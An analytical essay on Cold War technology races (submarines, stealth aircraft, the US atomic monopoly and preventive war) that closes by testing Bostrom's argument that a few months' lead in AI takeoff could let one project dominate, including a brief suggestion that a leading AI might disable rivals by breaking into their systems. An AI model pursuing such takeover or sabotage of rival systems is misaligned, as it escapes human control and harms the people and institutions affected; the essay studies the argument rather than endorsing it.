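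Many Americans blamed this change on two betrayals. John Walker, who had worked in US Navy communications, sold secrets to the KGB for nearly two decades until his arrest in 1985. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controls. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) reports that one model could move its cutting tools along nine axes, when CoCom's limit was two. Toshiba also sold four smaller machines as "drilling machines". According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, all of them were working in Leningrad by late 1984.

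The dates rule out the milling machines as the main cause. The Victor III, the first much quieter Soviet attack submarine, entered service in the late 1970s, and The National Interest's *Victor III* describes one colliding with the USS Drum in 1981, two years before the first Toshiba delivery. Design work on its still quieter successor, the Akula, began in the 1970s, and the first one was in the water by 1984. The machines could have improved the propellers of later boats. Toshiba said the Soviet Union already had similar equipment from France, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so. The American government estimated that new anti-submarine equipment would cost about $30 billion, but it was seeking damages and so had an interest in a high figure.

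Walker started spying early enough to have influenced Soviet work on quieter submarines. He mostly sold the keys to coded naval messages, from which the Soviet navy could learn how often American submarines were following its own. That would have given it a strong reason to spend money on making its submarines quieter. He is less likely to have taught Soviet engineers how to do so. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, write that his ring did pass on information about making American propellers, but that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to use it. The Toshiba machines may have been valuable because they provided the accuracy that Soviet machines lacked.

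Soviet designers therefore probably deserve most of the credit for the Victor III, though Walker's reports spurred them on. They were also better placed to compete in submarines than in computers, because they had been building nuclear submarines since the 1950s and the physics of noise did not change every few years as chips did.

### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects very little radar energy back to the radar, mainly because its shape deflects the energy elsewhere. Part of the mathematics behind stealth came from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in 1962 published a method for calculating how radio waves scatter from edges. The US Air Force had his work translated, and in the 1970s an engineer at the aircraft company Lockheed used the method in a computer program to predict the radar reflection of shapes made from flat panels.

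The result was the F-117, which entered service secretly in October 1983. It was so unstable that it could not fly without a computer constantly adjusting its controls. As Gilli and Gilli explain, the software for this grew out of more than twenty years of American work on computer-assisted flight. The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev, but its weakness in computers made it harder to calculate stealthy shapes and to control aircraft that had them. The country broke up without putting a stealth aircraft into service. Russia received its first production Su-57 in December 2020, 37 years after the F-117 entered service, and by then China had overtaken Russia.

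| American aircraft | In service | First foreign equivalent | In service | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117, the first stealth combat aircraft of any kind | 1983 | Chinese J-20 | 2017 | 34 |
| B-2, a long-range stealth bomber | 1997 | None | – | More than 29, unclosed |
| F-22, a stealth fighter for air combat | 2005 | Chinese J-20 | 2017 | 12 |
| F-35, a smaller multi-purpose stealth fighter | 2015 | Chinese J-35 | about 2025 | 10 |

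The 34-year gap overstates how long China needed, because it started work on a stealth fighter only in the late 1990s. The 12-year gap is probably too short, because the J-20 of 2017 was not as good as the F-22 of 2005. According to Gilli and Gilli, the J-20 has features at its sides and rear that make it easier to detect, and its engines are too weak for it to cruise efficiently above the speed of sound.

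### Whether imitation is getting harder

China's J-20 stealth fighter took about twenty years from launch to service, as long as the American F-22, even though China had more help than any Cold War spy could have given. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. The J-20 was not much cheaper than the F-22, at an estimated $100 million to $120 million per aircraft against $143 million.

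Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become too complex to copy easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components might interfere with each other, and 300 components form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 form 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers still have to find the ones that do. Software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

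Because of this complexity, a follower needs far more laboratories, test equipment and experienced staff before it can use foreign designs. An ordinary civilian industry no longer provides them, as it did in the First World War, when Rolls-Royce could go from making cars to making a reliable aircraft engine within a year. More of the necessary knowledge is also tacit and spread among thousands of engineers who each know a small part, so even the original maker can lose it. When the United States tried to make more Fogbank, a material for its nuclear warheads, it found few records and almost none of the old staff, and it needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

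By contrast, the follower soon caught up in the battleship race before the First World War. Britain commissioned the Dreadnought in 1906, with guns and engines that made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships and had ignored early intelligence about the design, but it matched the British ships within three to five years.

Two cases a century apart can't establish that complexity explains the difference in speed, because much else differed between them. Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial country, with steel and chemicals as good as Britain's or better, whereas China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet types of combat aircraft. These starting points may account for some of the difference. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also objects that governments would not bother with export controls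 if technical difficulty were enough to stop copying, and notes that countries can buy advanced weapons as well as imitate them. The Soviet computer industry fits the complexity argument well, but the submarines show that a determined follower could still close a long gap in a very demanding field.

Others argue that global trade and computer networks make technology spread faster than ever. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, feared that cyber-espionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". CNAS, a Washington research institute, observed in 2019 that the Soviet Union never matched American military technology but that China might.

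Later developments support this view more than Gilli and Gilli's examples did. In 2018, three of the four J-20s at China's main air show had Russian engines, which Gilli and Gilli took as a sign that Chinese engines were unreliable. At the 2021 show, the J-20 flew with Chinese engines. By 2025 China had built more J-20s than the United States had built F-22s. In September 2025 the Chinese navy showed a J-35 taking off from the aircraft carrier Fujian with an electromagnetic catapult, which no American stealth fighter had done from a ship.

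But this progress does not show that copying has become easy. China spent about $22 billion on developing combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, and its annual military budget rose roughly tenfold between 1991 and 2017. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it would fail. The Soviet Union could not have paid for a comparable effort in every field at once. The dates also don't show how the aircraft compare in quality, because outsiders cannot measure a J-35's radar reflection or inspect its software from photographs.

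## Why the American atomic monopoly did not bring domination

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country that could destroy a city with one aircraft. Yet by the end of 1949, communist governments had taken power in Czechoslovakia and mainland China, and the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. If a four-year lead in any Cold War technology could be decisive, it should have been this one. The United States kept its leads in computers and stealth aircraft for much longer, but neither gave it a realistic chance of ruling the world.

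### A small stockpile

In September 1945 planners in the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, in case of war with another great power. General Groves thought the number excessive. In early 1947 the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. When President Truman learned the state of the stockpile that year, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Military planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

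The government did not release official stockpile figures for these years until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. They are lower than the estimates in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a standard statistical reference. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the official counts for 1946 to 1948 are from mid-year.

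| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's series | Bombers able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 15 (August) |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 23 (December) |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 32 (start of 1948) |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | about 60 (late in the year) |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | no figure |

On either count, the United States reached the planners' minimum of 123 bombs only around 1949, the year its monopoly ended.

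For most of this period the only aircraft that could deliver the bomb was a specially modified B-29, and about a fifth of the Soviet target cities were too far away for its crew to return. At the beginning of 1948 only six crews were fully qualified for atomic missions. The bombs also came as components, which a trained team needed about two days to assemble. The wartime teams had gone back to civilian life, and the Army didn't form a new team until August 1947. The bombers, based in New Mexico, would have needed five or six days to prepare, collect their weapons and fly to a forward base, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

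Some of this weakness was avoidable. In August 1945 officials at the bomb project expected to produce about three bombs a month that autumn. At that rate the country would have had more than sixty by the middle of 1947, about five times as many as it did. Production fell short because the plutonium reactors were deteriorating, many of the staff left, and officials did not want to fill the stockpile with a design they already considered obsolete. Few people pressed for more bombs because few knew how small the stockpile was. In 1946, for example, one group of war planners assumed they could use 196 bombs.

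Secrecy also delayed the bombers. Modifying a B-29 cost only $32,500, but mechanics waited up to six months for security clearance, and by March 1947 officials had approved 124 applications while more than 3,200 were waiting. When the first B-45 jet bombers arrived that year, the Air Force found that they could not carry an atomic bomb, because nobody had told the manufacturer how big it was.

The American government would presumably have fixed these problems faster if it had been set on world domination, but it was sending its soldiers home. The Army, including its air forces, shrank from 8.3 million people during the war to fewer than a million by mid-1947.

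### What an atomic attack would have achieved

In January 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved a war plan called Trojan. Its air offensive would drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. That was probably more than the United States had at the time.

The Secretary of Defense had already asked what such an attack would do. A committee of six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, worked on the answer under an Air Force general, Hubert Harmon. In May 1949 Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated the results of the first phase, which was to last about 30 days:

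- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer worse.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die, and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise become casualties.
- The attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control. Most Soviet people would become more willing to fight.
- Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They would weaken later as they ran short of fuel and equipment.

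These were the results if everything went well. The committee had orders to assume that every bomb reached its target area, and it also assumed that half would land within 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) of the aiming point. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, sent his crews on a practice raid against an air base at Dayton, Ohio, at night and at combat altitude. In 303 simulated attacks, their average error was about 10,000 feet (three kilometres). At that distance, a bomb of the time would have left the base largely undamaged. A year later another Pentagon study estimated that 70 to 85 per cent of the attacking bombers would reach their targets, but that the force might lose 30 to 50 per cent of its aircraft.

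The Air Force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, protested that the committee had underestimated how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to recover from so much damage in so short a time. The Joint Chiefs added a note saying so, and called the predictions about morale "informed opinions" on a subject that nobody could evaluate firmly. That was fair, since no country has ever gone through such an attack. But the Soviet Union had recently kept fighting Germany despite losing about 27 million people and the regions that produced more than half of its coal and steel. Harmon also reached a conclusion that did not suit the Air Force, even though he had professional reasons to favor it.

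Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and they wanted the Air Force to be ready to use it early. But they did not think it could win the war alone.

The Soviet army was the other obstacle. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could mobilise 245 divisions, send 120 of them into Western Europe and overrun most of it in about 45 days. By mid-1947 the United States had one division in Europe. Historians have since argued that many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, so the danger was probably smaller than it looked. But American leaders had to plan with the estimates they had, which implied that a war would begin with the loss of the allies they wanted to protect. Under Trojan, the first 25 bombs would fall on the ninth day, and the planners expected the fighting to go on for years after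 that, much as it had in the Second World War.

### How long the leader expected its lead to last

American leaders did not know that their monopoly would last four years, and most of them expected it to last longer, so they may have felt less pressure to use it quickly. Gordin traces how Groves's estimates changed in late 1945. In September Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. In November the Senate heard his estimate of 15 to 20 years.

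Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war usually expected a Soviet bomb sooner than others did. But even among physicists, access to secrets did not reliably make predictions more accurate. Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which he later told a government hearing was "a bad guess".

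| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Actual time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, at a peacetime pace | September 1945 | 1952–55 | 47 months |
| Groves, if the Soviet Union worked in secret | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 45 months |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 | about 3 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | 16 months |
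| CIA | September 1948 | probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | 11 months |

The military services also tended to make forecasts that suited them. The Air Force, which would deliver the American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected a longer wait. In July 1947, when the joint intelligence committee predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 10 to 15 years, the Air Force dissented and correctly said that one was possible as early as 1949.

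Gordin blames much of the confusion on forecasters' failure to specify which event they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device, owning a sizeable stockpile or being able to hit an American city. People who agreed on "five years" could therefore be predicting different things for different reasons, and their agreement made them more confident than they should have been. The starting point was also vague. Forecasters who said "five years" in 1945 were often still saying it in 1947 and 1949, because it had come to mean five years from whenever they were asked. The CIA's two dates in 1948 fit different starting points, since mid-1950 was five years after the first American test and mid-1953 was five years after the forecast.

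So American officials expected their lead to last far longer than it did. This removed one reason to act quickly. It probably also made them less worried about the small stockpile, since they seemed to have plenty of time to build it up.

### Preventive war

A few people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected Stalin to give way, but was prepared for war if Stalin refused. Russell denied for years that he had held this view, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

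John von Neumann, who had worked on both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, went further and favoured an attack. He is often quoted as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark seems to date from about 1950, when the Soviet Union had tested a bomb but had very few. Von Neumann thought that once the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, war would be inevitable and much worse.

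Suppose an early war would kill *E* people, a later war would kill *L*, and fighting the early war would reduce the probability of the later one by *d*. The early war then saves lives on average only if *d* × *L* is greater than *E*. For example, if the early war would kill 10 million people and the later one 100 million (both figures invented), the early war would have to cut the risk of the later one by more than ten percentage points.

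Von Neumann was assuming that *d* was close to one, which requires that a later war was nearly certain and that an early one would prevent it. The first assumption looks wrong in hindsight, since the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, though that single outcome doesn't show whether the risk was 2 per cent or 50. The second was doubtful on Harmon and colleagues' evidence, because a Soviet government that survived the bombing would have every reason to build its own weapons as fast as possible. The calculation also leaves out the difference between killing millions of people for certain now and failing to prevent a war that might never come.

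In a broadcast in September 1950, Truman said, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war", and called such war a weapon of dictators. That month the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if someone gave him the order.

NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, is best known for urging Truman to increase military spending (Battle 2026, *Atomic Cowboys*), but it also considered preventive war and gave practical and moral reasons against it. NSC-68 said that an atomic attack could hurt the Soviet Union badly but would not make it capitulate, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Moral objections may well have been enough to stop Truman, but he never had to weigh them against a plan that his advisers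 expected to work.

Soviet leaders took the danger of an attack seriously. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, claimed that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin explains that the Soviet Union had reason to hint that it already had a bomb, in order to discourage an attack. It also had reason to keep quiet after its first test in 1949, when it still needed time to build more bombs. But an American aircraft detected the fallout within days, and Truman announced the test.

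### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous step in the production of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect all countries for secret work. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its own once the system was running. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no Security Council member could veto it.

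Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss control.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs and would always know how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons without any means of checking whether a Soviet project existed. At the end of December 1946, the commission considering the American plan voted for it by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The Soviet project was already well under way, and Kurchatov had started the first Soviet reactor only days before the vote.

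The veto clause was a real obstacle, because the United States could count on far more votes in the United Nations than the Soviet Union could. The Soviet Union might have been less hostile to a plan without that clause, but Stalin probably would not have accepted foreign inspectors. He had made the bomb his first priority and did not trust the Americans to give up theirs.

The offer failed mostly because of unwillingness on both sides. Russell wanted Truman to attach a threat to it, but Truman never did. He also had little to threaten with. The United States had about nine bombs that summer and exploded two of them in July, in tests against old warships at Bikini Atoll.

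### Threats and the Berlin blockade

American officials at first hoped that the bomb would strengthen their bargaining position without an explicit threat. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting the Soviets to be more accommodating. Molotov jokingly asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and made no important concessions. A year later Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and that there were too few to decide a war. He had an obvious reason to sound unimpressed, but Harmon and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion.

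The most serious test of the monopoly came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In July the United States sent B-29s to Britain. Newspapers treated them as atomic bombers, but none could carry an atomic bomb. Truman also refused to give the Air Force any bombs, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

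The blockade continued for another ten months. Britain and the United States supplied West Berlin by air, eventually delivering more than 5,000 tons of food, coal and other supplies a day, until the Soviet Union reopened the routes in May 1949. The American bomb did not persuade Stalin to lift the blockade in the summer of 1948. It may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting at the transports, though no one has shown that it did.

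A threat is more believable when it protects something the threatener already has. Stalin could believe that the United States might fight if he seized West Berlin, but he had much less reason to believe that it would start an atomic war to make him leave Poland or Czechoslovakia. Such a threat was even harder to make because Truman was not sure that he would order an atomic attack. In May 1948 he asked for a war plan that did not use atomic bombs, partly because he thought the American people might not allow their use "for aggressive purposes". The Secretary of Defense told the Joint Chiefs to ignore the request.

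### Superiority without a monopoly

The first Soviet test ended the monopoly but hardly changed the balance of forces. The table uses estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. For each year, the last column shows how many years earlier the United States had reached the Soviet Union's warhead count.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio | Soviet lag in numbers (approximate years) |
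|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 to 1 | 5 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 50 | 20 to 1 | 5 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 to 1 | 6 |
| 1961 | 24,126 | 2,471 | 10 to 1 | 6.5 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 8 to 1 | 7 |

The American lead in warheads appears to have grown from about five years to seven, longer than the gap between the first tests. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, so these lags could be wrong by a year or so. Lead time alone did not decide what the United States could do. Despite its longer lead, it had less freedom in 1962 than in 1949, because the Soviet Union could by then kill a large number of Americans.

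The United States probably had its best opportunity to attack between 1950 and 1953. It had hundreds of bombs by then, while the Soviet Union had a few dozen, and Soviet bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way flights. American leaders knew that this advantage would not last. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. He did not pursue the idea, and by the end of 1954 official policy ruled out preventive war.

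In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again demanded that Western troops leave Berlin. The American plan for nuclear war at the time was to launch almost everything at once against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The attack would have killed more than half of the Soviet population. Carl Kaysen, an economist on President Kennedy's staff, looked for a smaller option. By then American officials were learning that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. In early September Kaysen sent the president's military adviser a study of a surprise attack by a few dozen bombers, flying low to avoid radar. They would hit about 90 aiming points at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites and avoid the cities. The study estimated Soviet deaths at below one million, and perhaps not much above half a million.

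The attack was judged to have a fair chance of success, but a few surviving Soviet weapons could still kill millions of Americans. To illustrate the difficulty with invented success rates, suppose an attack on 90 sites destroys each one with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each site | Average number of sites that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
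| 95% | 4.5 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | 91% |

An attacker that succeeds at 95 per cent of the sites has done extraordinarily well by the standards of any earlier war, but is still almost certain to suffer retaliation. In a real attack, the outcomes at different sites would not be independent. If Soviet radar missed the bombers, they might destroy nearly all of the sites, while an early warning could save many at once. This dependence makes both a perfect result and a disastrous failure more likely.

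Kennedy's civilian advisers were divided, and some were horrified that anyone had written the study. Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official who usually favoured a hard line, worried about what a few surviving weapons would do to American cities. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that month that some Soviet long-range weapons would probably survive even if the United States struck first. Even an attack that destroyed all of those weapons would have left hundreds of shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe.

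Kennedy did not order the attack, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October. American superiority may have helped keep West Berlin out of Soviet hands, but it did not remove the new wall through the city or weaken Soviet control on the other side.

The Cuban missile crisis a year later is harder to interpret. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, which suggests that American nuclear strength mattered. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Six of his senior officials wrote in 1982 that the crisis had shown "not the significance but the insignificance of nuclear superiority". They knew what had worried them at the time, but they could not speak for Khrushchev, who may have been more impressed by the larger American arsenal.

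### Whether the lead was decisive

Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to achieve one, between 1945 and 1949 and for some time afterwards. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and then threatened or carried out a first strike on the industry behind any rival nuclear programme. Or it could have used its arsenal to bargain for a strong world government that alone had nuclear weapons. He treats the Baruch Plan as a version of this milder course.

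The stockpile figures rule out the simplest version of this claim. For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs, crews and suitable aircraft to defeat the Soviet Union, let alone dominate the world. Bostrom's wording allows for this, because he says the country may have been *in a position to achieve* an advantage. A government that kept its wartime army and put the bomb ahead of everything else would have had many more weapons by 1948. The United States lacked the means to dominate in 1948 in large part because, in 1945 and 1946, voters wanted their soldiers home and Congress wanted lower spending.

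The computer scientist Paul Christiano tentatively agrees with Bostrom. In 2018 he guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive and a two-year lead would not, and asked people who knew the history better to correct him. He thought the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but chose not to press its advantage.

Some readers objected that the stockpile was small and that Soviet jet fighters might have shot down the slow propeller-driven bombers. Another argued that a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or codebreaking would also have decided a major war, so the bomb was less unusual than Christiano supposed. That comparison assumes that the leader has many of its advanced weapons. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but for most of that time the United States had a few dozen bombs or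 fewer.

Stopping the Soviet atomic project, a more limited aim, would have needed fewer bombs but much better information. The Soviet Union had built its plants in secret and far from its borders, and the United States had no agents there, according to Gordin. Satellite photographs were more than ten years away. Bombers could have destroyed Moscow and still left the reactor in the Urals intact. The United States could have avoided having to find the reactor by threatening Stalin, but only if he believed the threat and let inspectors in. His behaviour over Berlin suggests that he would have defied it.

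Christiano's figure of four years may therefore be about right for a leader that mobilises from the first day, knows how long it has and is ready to kill millions of people. The United States met none of these conditions. Its four-year lead in the first test was not decisive, though Stalin might have done more with the same lead, since he already had the larger army in Europe.

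## From months of lead to a decisive advantage: the reasoning and its limits

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years without bringing domination, yet Bostrom thinks that a lead of six months could be enough in artificial intelligence. His reason is that AI might improve much faster than bombs or rockets did. The argument needs four premises:

1. The leading AI project will be ahead of its nearest rival by something like the Cold War gaps, a few months to a few years.
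2. That lead will last through the takeoff.
3. The final, fastest part of the takeoff will be shorter than the lead.
4. A project that finishes while its rivals are still near human level can dominate them before they catch up.

The six gaps are evidence only for the first premise. The other three depend on how AI develops and what it can do.

### A six-month lead in a one-year takeoff

In Bostrom's example, a project takes one year to get its AI from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence, far above any human. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the system. The project then reaches what he calls the *crossover*, after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and it reaches strong superintelligence in only three more months. A second project follows the same path six months behind.

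| Event | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Crossover | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

Both projects are in their takeoffs from month 6 to month 12. The leader could still dominate, because it finishes its takeoff three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

Suppose the slow phase lasts *a* months, the final phase *b* months and the lead is *L* months. The leader finishes at *a* + *b*, and the follower reaches the crossover at *L* + *a*. The leader finishes before the follower reaches the crossover if *a* + *b* < *L* + *a*, which simplifies to *L* > *b*, so the length of the slow phase doesn't matter. If the final phase takes three months, a lead of more than three months is enough whether the whole takeoff lasts one year or ten, as long as the lead holds.

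Five of Bostrom's six gaps exceed three months; the exception is human spaceflight, at one month. But two of the five are four months long, so if the final phase took five months instead of three, only three gaps would exceed it.

Even when *L* > *b*, the leader may not have enough time to disable its rival. The condition gives the leader six months as the only owner of a superintelligence, and for the last three of them the rival's AI is also improving itself quickly. Bostrom assumes that this is long enough. That is plausible if the AI can act through existing computers, for example by breaking into the rival's systems. If it first has to build factories and weapons, the leader would be more like the United States in late 1945, which had developed the atomic bomb but had very few of them.

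### Counting the gaps again

A leader whose lead is longer than the entire takeoff is in a stronger position, because it finishes before its rival begins. For a one-year takeoff, the lead must be more than 12 months. The table applies this test to Bostrom's gaps and to the gaps between first demonstrations, counting the Soviet fusion test of August 1953, the first American in orbit and the first full-range ICBM flights as first demonstrations.

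| Technology | Bostrom's gap (months) | Gap between first demonstrations (months) | Longer than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 | 49 | On both counts |
| Fusion bomb | 36 | 9 | Only on Bostrom's |
| Satellite launch | 4 | 4 | On neither |
| Human spaceflight | 1 | 10 | On neither |
| ICBM | 4 | 15 | Only by first demonstration |
| MIRV | 60 | 60 | On both counts |

Three of the six gaps exceed a year on either count, but they are not the same three. The fusion bomb, where the United States led, drops out, and the ICBM, where the Soviet Union led, comes in. The totals match by coincidence, and they might not match if shorter Atlas flights counted, since the ICBM gap would then shrink to about 12 months.

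Three out of six cases is too little evidence to establish a 50 per cent chance. Even if the six cases were independent and drawn at random, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 88 per cent. They are not independent, because the same two governments ran every race and the Soviet Union used versions of one rocket for its first ICBM, satellite and crewed spacecraft. Bostrom also did not draw them at random, and the list leaves out races that the follower never finished. The gaps do show that well-funded rivals who watch each other closely can still end up several months apart, which is enough to support the six-month example.

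The Cold War races also had only two serious competitors. Bostrom notes that if finishing times follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the first two projects shrinks only slowly as the number of projects grows. The next table shows this gap for finishing times with a standard deviation of 12 months, an invented figure.

| Number of projects | Expected gap between first and second (months) |
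|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 4.3 |

Going from two competitors to five shortens the expected gap by about 40 per cent, whatever the standard deviation. Reducing Bostrom's gaps by that much cuts the two four-month gaps to about 2.4 months and leaves only three of the six longer than the three-month final phase. This adjustment is crude because it treats the projects as equally strong and independent. Real projects copy each other, which narrows the gaps, but they also differ in money and talent, which widens them. Bostrom expects no more than a handful of serious contenders for any one technological goal.

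### Why months are the wrong unit

The value of a six-month lead depends on how much changes in six months. If an AI's capability doubles every *d* months, a follower that is *L* months behind has the capability the leader had *L* months ago, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
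| 6 months | 1.12 | 1.59 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2.52 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |

If performance doubles every two years, a six-month lead makes the leader 19 per cent better, but if it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times better. So a gap too short to matter much in rocketry could matter a great deal in AI, if AI improves much faster.

Even a factor of 64 need not be decisive. In 1950 the United States had about 74 times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and still could not dominate it. "Capability" is also vague, and nobody knows whether an AI that is 64 times as capable on some measure would win a conflict easily or only do the same work faster.

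Bostrom also considers growth that is faster than exponential. Before the crossover in this model, people outside the system make a constant effort, *c*, and its capability, *I*, doubles every 18 months. After the crossover the AI's own effort counts too, and it grows with the AI's capability:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

If the brackets contained only *c*, growth would be exponential. The added *I* makes each doubling quicker than the last. The table below includes a follower six months behind on the same path, with capability set to 1 at the crossover.

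| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | about 260 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but nearly all of the leader's advantage appears in the last month. Taken literally, the equation reaches infinity at 18 months, but Bostrom offers it only as an illustration. A real system would run into physical limits, and the follower would approach the same limits about six months later. The ratio would then fall back towards 1, unless the leader had used that time to stop the follower.

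### Whether the lead survives the speed-up

These calculations hold the lead at six months while progress accelerates. That is right if each project speeds up through its own work, but not if something speeds them all up together. Suppose the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present position, and capability doubles every six months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If better chips and published research make everybody six times faster, the lead and the doubling time both shrink to one month, and the leader is still ahead by the same factor of 2.

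Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, overlooked this point in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) and later published a correction. He was responding to Paul Christiano, who expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this gradual picture but put the chance that a single project could get far enough ahead to dominate at 30 per cent or more. Many people had taken the picture to mean that no single project could.

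He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For instance, he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it would take between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he expected that a project could keep one because spying and leaks would speed up much less than research. His example was the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to test a bomb.

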